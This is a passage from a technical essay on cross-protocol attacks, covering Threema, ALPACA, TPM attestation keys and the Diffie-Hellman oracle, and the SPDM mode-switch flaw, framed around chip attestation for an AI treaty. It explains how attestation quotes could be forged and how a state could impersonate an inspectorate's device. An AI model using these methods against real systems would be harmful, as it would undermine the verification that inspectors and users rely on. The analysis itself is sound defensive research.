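Several other attacks look similar but lack one of the conditions in the definition. A replay, for example, involves only one protocol. In the original version of the key distribution protocol that Canetti and colleagues hardened, an attacker could record the message that delivered a session key to Bob, later discover the key, and resend the message, and Bob would accept the old key as new. Every message in this attack comes from $P$, so $P$ was not safe on its own.

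A relay forwards messages between parties who don't know that someone is in the middle, and it usually doesn't involve a second protocol either. But adding one can turn a harmless relay into a serious attack. In the Station-to-Station protocol, two parties agree on a session key and sign the public values they used to make it. Gavin Lowe noticed that an attacker, Charlie, could pass Alice's opening message to Bob under his own name. Alice correctly believes that she is talking to Bob, while Bob believes that he is talking to Charlie. Canetti and colleagues thought it debatable whether this is an attack, since Alice is wrong only if she assumes that Bob thinks he is talking to her, and she has received no authenticated message confirming that. Suppose, though, that Alice is one of the monitoring devices that encrypt any challenge. Posing as Bob, Charlie sends her his own signature on the public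 values as a challenge, and she encrypts it under the session key, which Charlie doesn't know. Charlie forwards the result to Bob, and this completes the run in Charlie's name. From then on, whenever Alice answers one of Bob's challenges, Bob believes the answer came from Charlie.

In a downgrade, the attacker interferes with the negotiation so that the victims themselves run a weaker protocol or option. This would generally work just as well if the weak option had its own key. DROWN was different because the browser ran TLS throughout.

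Plain key theft is not a cross-protocol attack. It fails the definition's first condition because $P$ does not resist an attacker who already holds $S$. However, if the attacker can calculate the key only because of what $Q$ publishes in normal operation, as with the one-time number above, the attack is cross-protocol.

These distinctions depend on where one protocol ends and another begins. When John Kelsey described his talk on a mailing list in April 1997, Angelos Keromytis (1997) replied, in *Re: chosen protocol attack*, that the attack sounded a lot like an interleaving attack, in which the attacker combines messages from several runs of the same protocol. The two are close. For example, opening and resuming an SSL session can be counted as two protocols or as two parts of one. The practical test is whether someone who analysed the parts separately would have missed the attack, which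 Canetti and colleagues say was true of early SSL. An analyst should therefore say what $P$ is, what it is supposed to guarantee and against whom, before calling an attack cross-protocol.

### Threema: a text message that works as a login

Threema is a Swiss messaging app with over 10 million users, including the Swiss government and army. In *Three Lessons From Threema*, Paterson, Scarlata and Truong (2023) found seven attacks on the app, two of which came from interactions between its protocols.

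Threema uses one protocol to encrypt messages between users. Each user has a long-term key pair, and any two users can compute a common key from one's private key and the other's public key. A second protocol logs the user in to Threema's server. For each login, the app is supposed to create a temporary key pair and encrypt the temporary public key $X$ under the common key of the user and the server. The server decrypts this "vouch box" and checks that it contains $X$, which shows that the user approved the temporary key. Both protocols computed common keys in the same way. If an attacker could get an account with the server's public key, a victim writing to that account would encrypt the message under the same key that protects the vouch box.

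Paterson and colleagues found that they could get such an account. Threema's paid service for companies let customers register a public key without proving that they had the private key, and it accepted the server's public key. The researchers still needed a text message that was also a temporary public key. Threema put a byte with the value 1 before every text and between 1 and 254 bytes of padding after it. A single byte of padding also had the value 1. So the researchers generated key pairs until they found a 32-byte public key that began and ended with this byte and had 30 printable characters in between. The search took about $2^{50}$ attempts and 8,100 days of processor time on several computing clusters, but they only had to do it once, because the same key works against every user.

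The attacker must then persuade the victim to send those 30 characters to the account, for example as a code to claim a prize. The padding has the right length once in 254 times. When it does, the encrypted text is a valid vouch box for a temporary key whose private half the attacker knows. The attacker can then log in as the victim indefinitely, see who writes to the victim and when, and make messages disappear. The messages stay encrypted, and the attacker never learns the victim's long-term private key.

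This meets the definition, with $P$ as the login protocol, $Q$ as the messaging protocol, and the user's private key as the shared secret. An outsider with no access to $Q$ had no known way to forge a vouch box. The mechanism is a message valid in two protocols, although the attacker also used the victim as an oracle by dictating the text. If the two protocols had used different keys, the attack would have failed whichever account the attacker chose, and Threema's repair included deriving separate keys. The company service also accepted a public key without checking who owned it. A proper check would have closed that route, but Paterson and colleagues had another, through a bug in the software that Threema used for backups on Android. Threema reported that nobody had previously registered the server's key through the service.

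The same paper describes another attack that has the same result but does not use the messaging protocol. An attacker who has recorded a login and somehow obtained the temporary private key can reuse the old vouch box in new logins indefinitely. This attack is not cross-protocol, because it only replays part of a login after a key has leaked.

Interference also worked in the other direction. When a new user registered, the server sent the app a message and a public key, and the app proved that it had the user's private key by encrypting the message to that public key. A malicious server could send Bob's public key and an incriminating message. Alice's app would then produce a valid message from Alice to Bob without showing her anything, and the server could deliver it at any time. The app repeated the exchange about once a day when it looked for contacts, so the server could collect a new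 forgery each time. Here $P$ is the messaging protocol and the attacker is the server, which the messaging encryption was supposed to protect against. Another researcher had found this flaw earlier, and Threema fixed it in December 2021.

### ALPACA: the right certificate on the wrong server

*ALPACA* (Brinkmann, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on TLS that requires no forgery or decryption. TLS can protect web pages, mail, file transfers and other traffic, but it does not tie a connection to the application the client intends to use. Many organisations use a wildcard certificate, which is valid for every name under a domain such as bank.com. An attacker in the middle can therefore redirect a browser's connection from the bank's website to its file server. Because the file server's certificate is also valid for the website's name, the browser completes the TLS handshake and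 sends a web request to a machine that expects file transfer commands.

The result depends on how the server handles input it can't parse. For example, a mail server might repeat part of the request in an error message. If that part contains a script, the browser may run it as though it came from the bank's website. Brinkmann and colleagues showed that in realistic conditions an attacker could use this to steal login cookies or run arbitrary scripts. Their scans found 1.4 million web servers open to this kind of confusion, and 114,000 of these could be attacked through a server with exploitable behaviour.

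ALPACA is a cross-protocol attack if $P$ is web browsing over TLS and $Q$ is file transfer over TLS. It isn't an attack on TLS alone, because the browser does get an encrypted connection to a machine with a valid certificate for the name. But users also care that the page came from the website. The attack needs $Q$ because redirecting the browser to the correct web server would gain the attacker nothing. $P$ and $Q$ share a secret because servers with the same certificate hold the same private key. ALPACA therefore meets the definition, which doesn't require anyone to misuse a cryptographic operation. Its mechanism is the same as Threema's: the file server's handshake signature is equally valid as the start of a web session.

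With separate keys, the result of the test depends on which names the file server's certificate covers. If the certificate names only the file server, the browser rejects the connection and the attack fails. If it also covers the website's name, the attack still works. The simulation argument fails here because the browser accepts the file server's key for web sessions but would never accept one that the attacker made up. Strictly speaking, this variant falls outside the definition, but it would be just as damaging in a treaty. Giving a chip separate keys for quotes and log heads would help little if the inspectorate's software accepted either key for both.

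## Attestation keys that also sign other data

The key that signs quotes is the most dangerous key in a device to use for anything else. A quote is a string of bytes with a signature, and the verifier trusts it on the assumption that the device wrote those bytes itself after measuring its own software. If the same key also signs bytes that somebody else wrote, a valid signature no longer shows that the device wrote what it signed. The outside attackers in DROWN and Threema had to find a way to reach the key, but the prover in a treaty can send the device commands at any time.

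The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for PCs, servers and other devices specified by an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, has a well-documented defence against this. The chip holds keys and a set of registers for measurements. As the host computer boots, its software sends the TPM a hash of each component it loads, and the TPM adds this to the hash chain in a register. When the verifier requests a quote, the TPM builds a data structure and signs it. *TPM2 Quote* lists its main fields as a marker, the type of structure, the name of the signing key, and extra data from the caller, which can carry the verifier's challenge. The quote also contains a hash of the register values. The host sends the values themselves separately, along with a log of what it loaded, and the verifier checks that they all agree.

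### Forging a quote with an ordinary signing key

A TPM can also hold ordinary signing keys, which sign any digest the host submits. Suppose a verifier accepted quotes under such a key. A host running forbidden software could then do the following:

1. Receive the verifier's challenge.
2. Work out the register values that approved software would have produced, or copy them from an earlier honest boot.
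3. Write a quote in the correct format, with the challenge and a hash of those values.
4. Hash the result and ask the TPM to sign the digest, as if it belonged to an ordinary document.

Because the signature is genuine, the verifier can't distinguish this quote from a real one. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) warns that under such a key "quotes and certifications can be forged", so the verifier has to trust whoever is authorised to use the key, which in a treaty would be the state under inspection.

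### Restricted keys and the marker

To prevent this, the creator of a TPM key can give it the "restricted" attribute. A restricted signing key signs only digests that the TPM has computed itself, either from a structure it composed, such as a quote, or from data supplied by the host. Every structure the TPM composes begins with a fixed four-byte marker, FF 54 43 47, whose last three bytes spell "TCG". If the data came from the host, the TPM first checks that they don't begin with this marker.

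Hashing and signing are separate commands, so the TPM needs a way to recognise the digest of data it has already checked. When outside data pass the check, the TPM returns the digest with a ticket, which only the TPM can make, certifying that a restricted key may sign that digest. The host presents both when it requests the signature. Without a ticket, the TPM won't sign the digest with a restricted key, because the digest alone doesn't show what data it came from. The host can send long data in pieces, and the TPM issues a ticket only if the complete data didn't start with the marker.

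To pass off a false quote $Q$, which must begin with the marker, the host needs a signature on $H(Q)$. The TPM will not produce $Q$ itself, because it reports its registers accurately, and it will not issue a ticket for $Q$, because of the marker. The host would therefore need other data $D$, without the marker, such that $H(D) = H(Q)$. Finding such a hash collision is infeasible, so the host cannot feasibly forge the quote, assuming that no other command uses the key in a way that helps the attacker.

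A restricted key can still sign quotes, certificates for other keys in the TPM, readings of the TPM's clock, audit records and ordinary documents. In the previous generation, TPM 1.2, identity keys could sign only structures that the chip had produced. The Trusted Computing Group relaxed this rule so that, for example, an attestation key could sign a request for a certificate. The marker distinguishes the TPM's own structures from everything else, and the type field distinguishes those structures from each other. The group has revised the specification several times since 2019, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists version 185, from March 2026, as the latest.

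The marker doesn't distinguish one kind of outside data from another, so if two programs have messages signed under the same restricted key, a diary entry from one can still be mistaken for an order from the other. A signature on outside data also doesn't show that the data are true. If a host kept its own activity log and had the TPM sign each log head as outside data, the quotes would still be reliable. But the log heads would be worthless as evidence, because the host could invent a different log and get its head signed the same way.

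The TPM handles the log of its own commands better. It keeps an audit register, which it updates after each command on a chosen list:

$$a_{\text{new}} = H(a_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \text{hash of command} \,\|\, \text{hash of response}).$$

An untrusted party can store the full log, because anyone can recompute the chain and compare the result with the value the TPM signs. The signed structure is in effect a log head. The TPM composes it, so it begins with the marker. It also includes a counter that goes up whenever a new log starts, which makes a missing log noticeable. One key can therefore sign both quotes and log heads without anyone confusing them, as long as the device composes both and the verifier checks the type.

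### Verifiers that forgot the marker

The verifier must also check that each quote begins with the marker. GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-5495-c38w-gr6f* describes a quote-checking program that didn't. In the demonstration, the attacker writes a false quote with something other than the marker in the first four bytes and asks the TPM to hash it. Because the data don't begin with the marker, the TPM follows its rules in issuing a ticket and signing the digest with a restricted key. The program then accepts the result as a quote only because it doesn't check the first four bytes.

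Mondoo's *CVE-2024-29040* records the same omission in tpm2-tss, a software library for working with TPMs. The library accepted any number in the marker's place until its developers fixed the problem in version 4.1.0. The entry rates the flaw's severity at only 4.3 out of 10. An inspectorate would have reason to rate it much higher, since the flaw lets a machine misreport its own software, which is what the inspectorate wants to know about.

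### The permanent key behind the attestation key

A quote is convincing only if the verifier knows that the attestation key is inside a genuine TPM. The TPM has another key for this purpose, the endorsement key, which it can derive from a permanent secret seed. In the simplest design, the endorsement key would sign a certificate for the attestation key. But the endorsement key would then be a signing key too, and someone would have to make sure it never signed anything misleading.

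The TPM can avoid this by using the endorsement key only to decrypt. The attestation key has a name, which is a hash of its public part and its attributes, including whether it is restricted. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The host sends a certifying authority the public endorsement key and the attestation key's name.
2. The authority encrypts a large random number for the endorsement key and ties it to that name.
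3. The TPM decrypts the number and releases it only if it has loaded the key with that name.
4. The host returns the number, and the authority certifies the attestation key.

Decryption keys can cause confusion too, because the TPM stores private keys and other secrets encrypted outside the chip. The Trusted Computing Group gives the example of an attacker who takes an encrypted private key and alters its public description so that the key looks like ordinary sealed data. The attacker then submits it to the command that unseals data, hoping the TPM will return the private key. An integrity check that covers the public description prevents this. The TPM also uses different labels to derive the protection for credentials and for keys in transit between TPMs, so an object of one kind fails the check for the other.

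These precautions apply to restricted keys. The specification also allows an unrestricted key to both sign and decrypt, the kind of sharing that made signature forgery possible in DROWN. It forbids a restricted key from doing both, though the stated reason is compliance with a US government standard, not the danger of such attacks.

An AI accelerator that produces quotes needs a similar chain, with a permanent secret that identifies the chip, a key that signs the quotes, and a way to link the two. To assess such a chip, a verifier would have to know what each key signs and at whose request, and in particular whether any command, such as a diagnostic function or a step in opening an SPDM session, makes the attestation key sign a digest from outside the chip.

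Baker and colleagues propose that the system software sign messages with the chip's private key, but they leave this question open. Taken literally, their proposal makes the key unrestricted, so the verifier would have to trust every approved version of the software. A single version with a poorly written signing function could be used to produce a quote that names a different version. A hardware rule like the TPM's would prevent this because the software could not write its own quotes.

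### The Diffie-Hellman oracle in TPM 2.0

The marker controls which messages a restricted key signs, but one published attack didn't depend on the message. *A TPM Diffie-Hellman Oracle* (Acar, Nguyen and Zaverucha, 2013) showed that a host could use two TPM commands to raise any element of a mathematical group to the power of a private key, which is the central step of Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

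The two commands existed for direct anonymous attestation, in which a device proves that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. TPM 1.2 supported only one such scheme. The Trusted Computing Group wanted TPM 2.0 to support several, based on different mathematical assumptions. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, explains that the Group put only a simple common core into the chip and let the host's software build the different schemes around it.

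That core is essentially a Schnorr signature. The scheme uses a group of prime order $p$ with a generator $g$. The private key is a number $x$, and the public key is $y = g^x$. Signing a message $m$ takes three steps:

1. The command TPM_Commit chooses a secret signing nonce $w$ and returns $W = g^w$.
2. The host computes $c = H(W \,\|\, m)$.
3. The command TPM_Sign takes $c$ and returns $r = cx + w \bmod p$.

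The signature is the pair $(c, r)$. The verifier computes $g^r / y^c$, which should equal $W$, and checks that hashing this value with $m$ gives $c$. The random $w$ hides $x$ in the third step.

In Schnorr's scheme, the base in the first step is always $g$. TPM_Commit accepted any base $h$, because some of the anonymous schemes need the chip to work with a base that comes from outside. A host could therefore submit an $h$ of its choice, receive $W = h^w$, send any nonzero $c$, receive $r = cx + w$, and calculate

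$$\left(\frac{h^r}{W}\right)^{1/c} = \left(h^{cx}\right)^{1/c} = h^x.$$

For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 form a group of order 11. Let the private key be $x = 7$. The host submits $h = 3$. The TPM chooses $w = 6$ and returns $3^6$, which is 16 modulo 23. The host sends $c = 1$ and gets back $6 + 7 = 13$, or 2 modulo 11. It computes $3^2 = 9$ and divides by 16 modulo 23, which gives 2 because $2 \times 16 = 32$ is 9 modulo 23. This is $3^7$ modulo 23, which the host has found without learning $x$.

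The marker did not help, because the calculation works for any nonzero $c$. Even with a restricted key, the host could have the TPM hash a harmless document and use that digest as $c$.

### How much the oracle gave away

A host can feed each answer back in as the next base. It starts with $g$ and gets $g^x$, then $g^{x^2}$, and after $k$ queries it has $g^{x^k}$. This helps when $k$ divides $p - 1$, because $x^k$ can then take only $(p-1)/k$ different values modulo $p$. An algorithm by Jung Hee Cheon finds the right one in about $\sqrt{p/k}$ steps and then picks $x$ out of $k$ candidates in about another $\sqrt{k}$. Without the oracle, the best known method for elliptic curves takes about $\sqrt{p}$ steps. (A similar method works when $k$ divides $p + 1$, and commonly used curves have plenty of suitable divisors.)

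Acar and colleagues calculated that a million queries would reduce the security of a 256-bit key from $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{118}$. Collecting the answers would take little more than a day at ten queries a second, but $2^{118}$ steps are still far beyond any attacker. Camenisch and colleagues write that, on a family of curves suited to anonymous attestation, the oracle could reduce 128 bits of security to 85. Such a loss would take about $2^{86}$ queries by the formula that Acar and colleagues use. Each query depends on the answer to the previous one, so even at a million queries a second this would take over two trillion years. The figure therefore matters more for security proofs than for the safety of actual chips.

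The loss of anonymity was a more practical problem. In these schemes, each anonymous signature contains a random base $b$ and the value $b^x$. An intruder who took over a host could collect old signatures, use the TPM to compute $b^x$ for each one with a single query, and identify those made on that machine by checking which values matched. The designers had wanted past signatures to stay anonymous even if someone later compromised the host.

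The oracle could also reduce the security of a key used only for ordinary signatures by ten bits. TPM_Commit was intended for anonymous attestation, but it accepted elliptic-curve signing keys meant for other schemes. This is a cross-protocol weakness, since the loss disappears if the anonymous scheme has its own key.

### Closing the oracle

After Acar and colleagues reported the problem, the Trusted Computing Group first enforced that separation by limiting the commands to keys explicitly marked for protocols such as anonymous attestation. The tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_commit(1)* reflects this rule by requiring a key with an anonymous signing scheme. The restriction protected ordinary keys from the oracle but left the anonymous attestation keys exposed.

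Protecting these keys meant stopping the host from choosing any base it liked. One way is for the host to send a name, which the TPM hashes to obtain the base. The host then can't submit an earlier answer $g^x$ as the base, because it would have to find a name that hashes to $g^x$. The Trusted Computing Group had already made this change to another input of the same command, to close an earlier oracle in TPM 1.2, but it couldn't simply do the same here. In one family of anonymous schemes, the issuer of the device's credential must know a secret relation between the base and another value, and nobody can find a name that hashes to such a base. A method of revoking misbehaving devices by their past signatures also needed bases from an outside list.

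Other researchers had proposed letting the host choose a base only if it could prove that it already knew $h^x$, so the TPM's answer would give it no new information. But the TPM would have needed a new kind of record for approved bases, and the revocation method still wouldn't have worked. Camenisch and colleagues instead adopted hashing and redesigned the anonymous schemes and the revocation method to work with it. They proved that if the hash function behaves like a random one, anyone could simulate the revised commands without knowing the private key, so the TPM's answers reveal nothing useful about that key beyond what the public key reveals. When they published, the Trusted Computing Group had adopted some of their changes and was reviewing the rest.

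Patton and Shrimpton (2019), in *Security in the Presence of Key Reuse*, attribute such weaknesses to the demand that the TPM support so many protocols, which led to a flexible interface with subtle flaws. Acar and colleagues also saw a benefit in this flexibility, since the oracle might allow more cryptographic protocols to use the TPM's protection. The designers of a treaty chip would probably also be tempted to make its interface flexible, because each general-purpose command saves building several specific ones.

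### When the key itself is stolen

Restricted keys and careful commands offer no protection once someone has extracted the key, and attacks on server processors reported in 2025 and 2026 make extraction a real possibility. The thief can then misuse the key in every role it has. If the key signs only quotes, the thief can misreport the software, but log heads signed with another key may still contradict the false quotes. If it also signs log heads, the thief can forge a log that matches the quotes.

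Separate keys help only if stealing one doesn't also give the thief the other. If both are stored in the same memory, an attacker may well steal them together. If a device derives both from one root secret, anyone who extracts the root and knows how the device derives its keys can recompute them. With a one-way derivation, however, a thief who has only the quote key can't recover the root or compute the log key. The verifier could then keep relying on the log while retiring the stolen key and certifying a new one.

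## A mode-switch attack on the SPDM device attestation standard

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that hardware components use to prove their identity, report their firmware and exchange encrypted messages. The industry association DMTF develops it, and its supporters include NVIDIA, Intel, Google and Dell. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) showed that an attacker without any keys could open an SPDM session with a device and pass as an authenticated partner. The attack worked because the device stored temporary secrets from two procedures in the same place. SPDM's long-term keys were separate, whereas the TPM's problems came from using one key for several purposes.

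Each SPDM connection has a requester, which sends requests, and a responder, which answers them. For example, a server's main processor might be the requester and an AI accelerator the responder. A device can take either role, but not both on the same connection, as *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains. The two devices first agree on a version, their capabilities and the algorithms they will use. The requester can then send a challenge and ask for a quote of the responder's firmware measurements. The devices can also open an encrypted session, which is the step the attack exploits.

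### Two ways to open a session

In certificate mode, the requester picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$ in a KEY_EXCHANGE message. The responder picks its own secret $b$ and returns $g^b$ with a signature, which the requester checks against the responder's certificate. Both can now compute $g^{ab}$, but an eavesdropper can't. The requester completes the handshake with a FINISH message. It can also choose to authenticate itself with its own certificate. If it doesn't, the responder doesn't know who it is talking to, just as a website doesn't know who is visiting until they log in.

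In pre-shared-key mode, the two devices already share a secret key, the PSK, which the manufacturer may have installed. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2023) recommends this mode especially for devices that can't process certificates. A responder doesn't have to store its PSKs, because it can derive each one from a permanent device secret and a public value that the requester sends. The requester starts the handshake with PSK_EXCHANGE, and both devices contribute random values and derive session keys from the PSK. The requester then sends PSK_FINISH, which contains an HMAC, a check value that only someone with the right key can compute. The handshake has no signatures, so a device proves its identity by showing that it knows the PSK.

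(A third mode resembles certificate mode, but the devices hold each other's public keys in advance.)

Every mode derives its session secrets in the same way from a starting secret $K$, which is $g^{ab}$ in certificate mode and the PSK in pre-shared-key mode. Leaving out some inputs, the secrets for the requester's messages are

$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}(0, K), \quad s_{\text{req}} = \mathrm{KDF}(s, \text{"req"}, T), \quad f_{\text{req}} = \mathrm{KDF}(s_{\text{req}}, \text{"finished"}).$$

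Here KDF is a one-way function for deriving keys, and $T$ is the messages exchanged so far. The requester encrypts its finishing message with $s_{\text{req}}$ and computes the HMAC inside it with $f_{\text{req}}$, the "finished key".

In pre-shared-key mode, a correct HMAC proves the requester's identity, because nobody can compute $f_{\text{req}}$ without the PSK. In certificate mode, anyone can start a handshake and compute $f_{\text{req}}$ from their own $a$ and the responder's $g^b$, so a correct HMAC shows only that the same party started and finished the handshake and that nobody altered the messages in between.

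### Starting in one mode and finishing in the other

The attacker needs only a connection to the responder:

1. It agrees on a version and algorithms with the responder and sends KEY_EXCHANGE with its own $g^a$.
2. The responder returns $g^b$ and its signature. It also computes $s_{\text{req}}$ and $f_{\text{req}}$ from $g^{ab}$ and stores them. The attacker computes the same values. So far, both have followed the rules of certificate mode.
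3. Instead of FINISH, the attacker sends PSK_FINISH. It computes the HMAC with $f_{\text{req}}$ and encrypts the message with $s_{\text{req}}$.
4. The responder decrypts the message with its stored $s_{\text{req}}$ and checks the HMAC with its stored $f_{\text{req}}$. Both operations succeed, so it accepts.

The responder now treats the handshake as completed with a device that holds the PSK, although nobody has used the PSK and the attacker knows all the session keys.

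The HMAC could have exposed the switch, because it is supposed to cover the whole conversation, including PSK_EXCHANGE and its response. But these two messages were never sent, and the responder left their places empty when it computed the HMAC. The attacker did the same, so the values matched. NIST's *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, the flaw's entry in a US government vulnerability database, says the session hashes would have been expected to fail. One of the categories it assigns to the flaw is "Incomplete Internal State Distinction", which fits because the responder did not keep track of which mode it was in.

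### Why separate proofs missed the attack

The same three researchers had already proved each mode secure in 2023, using the protocol checker Tamarin. They had divided SPDM into four models, one for device attestation and one for each of the three modes. In the model of pre-shared-key mode, a finished key could come only from a PSK, so a requester with the right finished key had to know the PSK. The proof was correct for that model. But a real responder that also supports certificate mode can hold a finished key from that mode, and none of the models included this possibility.

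For the 2024 analysis, Cremers and colleagues built a single model that included all the modes and let devices open any number of sessions. They represented each message a device can accept as a separate transition, with the standard's conditions for accepting it. Some other tools encourage analysts to describe a protocol role as a program that receives PSK_EXCHANGE and then waits for PSK_FINISH. Such a model would have missed the attack even with all the modes included, because its responder could never receive PSK_FINISH without first receiving PSK_EXCHANGE. Cremers and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier analyses of payment cards, Bluetooth and other large systems for the same hidden assumption about message order.

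Tamarin found the attack only while the researchers were guiding the proof by hand. When they ran it without guidance to prove mutual authentication, it got stuck elsewhere and had not found the attack after four hours. A failed automatic search of a model this large is therefore weak evidence that no attack exists.

### Tests and affected devices

Cremers and colleagues tested the attack on version 2.3.1 of libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, using DMTF's emulator for both devices. They created the attacker by replacing the call that sends FINISH in the requester's code with the one that sends PSK_FINISH, and left the responder's code unchanged. The logs show that the responder accepted the message and then exchanged encrypted application data with the attacker. The paper doesn't report an attack on a physical chip.

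The flaw went back to version 1.0.0, from December 2021. The researchers found only one other implementation that supported pre-shared-key mode, a Rust version of libspdm, and it was vulnerable too. They report that the flaw received a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10. DMTF released a patch about two months after they reported it, and the details became public in May 2023, well before the paper appeared. NIST's entry describes the flaw as affecting versions "prior to version 2.3.1", but that can't be right, because the researchers attacked 2.3.1 itself. Snyk's *Incomplete Internal State Distinction Affecting DMTF/libspdm package, versions [,2.3.2)* (2023) advises users to upgrade to 2.3.2 or later.

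The sources disagree about whether the standard was also at fault. According to NIST's entry, the specification doesn't contain the vulnerability, but Cremers and colleagues concluded that version 1.2.1 allowed the attack. In version 1.3.0, some of the messages that the HMAC must cover are marked "if issued", but PSK_EXCHANGE is not, so one could argue in NIST's favour that a session without it should always have failed. But 1.3.0 is the repaired version, and it also contains an explicit rule against the attack. If the intended behaviour had been obvious, the reference implementation would probably have followed it. The Rust version is weaker evidence that the specification was unclear, since its developers may have copied the logic of the original library.

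According to NIST, a responder was vulnerable only if it supported both certificate mode and pre-shared-key mode and required mutual authentication. It also had to support the full version of pre-shared-key mode, in which the responder contributes a random value. Very simple devices can leave this value out, and the requester then doesn't send PSK_FINISH, so the attacker has no message to misuse. However, DMTF warns that an attacker can record the messages that opened an old session with such a device and replay them to open a bogus one, although this doesn't reveal any secrets as long as the old keys remain safe.

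### What the attacker gains

The attack lets an attacker impersonate the requester to the responder. It doesn't give the attacker the responder's private key or a way to forge its signature on measurements. A verifier that sends a fresh challenge and checks the signed answer still gets a true report of the device's firmware, provided the device is sound.

The harm a false requester can do depends on what the responder allows authenticated requesters to do. Suppose a treaty chip accepted new monitoring settings only from the inspectorate's device, which it recognised by a PSK. The prover controls the cables in its own data centre, so it could connect to the chip, use the mode switch to pose as the inspectorate's device, and change the settings without opening either device. The chip's quotes would remain genuine, and the inspectorate would notice the change only if the quotes covered the settings.

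DMTF's specification describes another gap between attestation and sessions, which could mislead the verifier more directly. A requester might receive signed measurements from one device and then open a session in pre-shared-key mode. The session's HMAC does not tie it to the earlier signature, so the session could be with a different device. DMTF advises requesters not to open such a session after receiving a signed response unless they have another way to link the two, which it leaves designers to find. An inspectorate that ignored this advice might receive measurements from an approved chip and later reports from a different one.

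### The repair and its proof

The attack had two causes: the responder didn't check which mode a session had started in, and it kept the secrets from every mode in the same variables. Fixing either would have stopped it. Cremers and colleagues recommended the first repair because libspdm already had a yes-or-no flag, `use_psk`, which requesters used to choose a mode. The responder now had to use it too:

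| Finishing message | Session began with PSK_EXCHANGE | Session began with KEY_EXCHANGE |
|---|---|---|
| PSK_FINISH | Accept | Reject |
| FINISH | Reject | Accept |

DMTF added the check to the library and the corresponding rules to version 1.3.0 of the standard. A responder that receives PSK_FINISH must now verify that the session began with PSK_EXCHANGE.

The researchers then added the flag to their combined model and proved that, in the repaired protocol, the responder is who it claims to be, the measurements reach the requester unaltered, both sides are authenticated at the end of a mutually authenticated handshake in every mode, and the attacker never learns the handshake secrets. The attacker in the model controls the whole network and can obtain false certificates in the names of honest devices, but the secrecy result for certificate mode assumes that both certificates in the handshake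 are honest.

The final model has about 3,800 lines and 71 rules, more than twice the size of the largest earlier one. Tamarin verified 42 statements about it, of which 13 express the main security properties, 14 are intermediate results and 15 check that the model behaves as intended. Tamarin proves the main properties and intermediate results in less than three hours, but the project took three to four months, even though it built on the earlier models. Mutual authentication alone needed 261 proof steps, compared with 53 in the earlier model of certificate mode.

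This is strong evidence that the repaired design has no attack of the same kind within the model. The proof is symbolic, so it assumes perfect encryption and signatures and ignores programming errors. It also can't cover the custom requests that SPDM lets manufacturers add later, and Cremers and colleagues warn that a badly designed one could break most of the guarantees. Such a request would be a new protocol with access to the same secrets, which is the condition for a chosen protocol attack.

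### A shared storage slot

Key separation usually applies to long-term keys, and SPDM largely followed it. The responder's signing key was different from the PSK, and DMTF's specification requires devices that can act as both requester and responder to use a different PSK for each role. Replacing either key with a new one would not have affected the attack. In the definition of a cross-protocol attack, $P$ is pre-shared-key mode, $Q$ is certificate mode, and $S$ is the temporary secrets $s_{\text{req}}$ and $f_{\text{req}}$. The two modes shared $S$ because the responder stored these values in one mode and read them back in the other.

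Separate storage for each mode could have stopped the attack, since the responder would have looked for a finished key from pre-shared-key mode and found none. Cremers and colleagues note that this works only if the software rejects an empty slot. The concern is realistic, because the same software had already computed an HMAC over two missing messages instead of rejecting them. They consider separating the entire state of each mode more thorough.

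Labelling the derived keys would not have prevented the attack. Modern protocols such as TLS 1.3 add a distinct label whenever they derive a key for a new purpose. SPDM 1.2 had no such labels for its modes, but its derivations included the messages exchanged so far, which always differ between modes, so honest sessions in different modes would not produce the same keys by accident. In the attack, however, the responder derived only one set of keys and used it in the wrong mode. If it had instead derived a specially labelled finished key from the stored secret $s$ when PSK_FINISH arrived, the attacker, who also knew $s$, could have derived the same key. To prevent the attack, the responder had to either check the mode or use the PSK, which the attacker didn't know.

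Cremers and colleagues still recommend using labels when deriving and using keys, because labels make a protocol easier to analyse. The differences between SPDM's key derivations were so deep inside the message records that Tamarin had trouble using them, so the researchers had to add labels to their model. SPDM also labels the data it signs, but those labels protect signatures, and the attacker didn't forge one.

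### SPDM since the repair

Shared storage may still make SPDM vulnerable. Its developers told Cremers and colleagues that devices with little memory may keep one store of certificates for all their connections. The requester chooses which certificate to authenticate with, and a certificate doesn't have to contain a device identifier. An attacker could therefore claim to be one device and authenticate with its own certificate, which the responder had stored during another connection. Certificates and pre-shared public keys also share a numbering scheme, which could allow a new mode switch between the two. The `use_psk` flag has the same value in both modes, so the researchers advised developers to record the exact mode. They also criticised version 1.3 for adding more ways to install keys during a protocol run.

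DMTF (2026) announced in March that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted SPDM 1.3.1, a later version than the one that introduced the mode check. StorageNewsletter's *Industry Standards Groups Advance Security with SPDM Standard* describes an extension to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The proof for version 1.2 doesn't cover these additions, so anyone relying on it for a newer device would first have to extend the model and rerun the analysis.

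## Commitments that share secrets with signatures

SPDM's two modes shared temporary secrets even though their long-term keys were separate. A device's commitments and signatures can also share secrets, which is easy to overlook because making a commitment often requires no key. When a state commits to a model's weights, the inspectorate relies on the commitment being binding and the state relies on it being hiding. A shared secret can destroy either property, and in one case it exposes the signing key instead.

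### Salted hashes

The commitment $c = H(m \,\|\, r)$ has no key. To open it in two ways, its owner would have to find two inputs with the same digest, and no signature under any key would help with that. (Everyone must agree on the length of $r$. Otherwise the owner could move the boundary and pass off the first byte of $r$ as the last byte of $m$.)

Hiding depends on the salt $r$, so it can fail only through the way the device generates $r$. Fresh random bytes are safe. The invented treaty chip described earlier computes the salt from its root secret and a counter, $r_i = F(R, i)$, which is also safe as long as the chip never outputs $F(R, i)$ for another purpose. But the chip might also have a command that creates session identifiers by computing $F(R, n)$ for a number $n$ chosen by the caller. Anyone who can call that command with $n = i$ would get the salt of commitment $i$, and could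 then hash plausible secrets with it until one matches the commitment.

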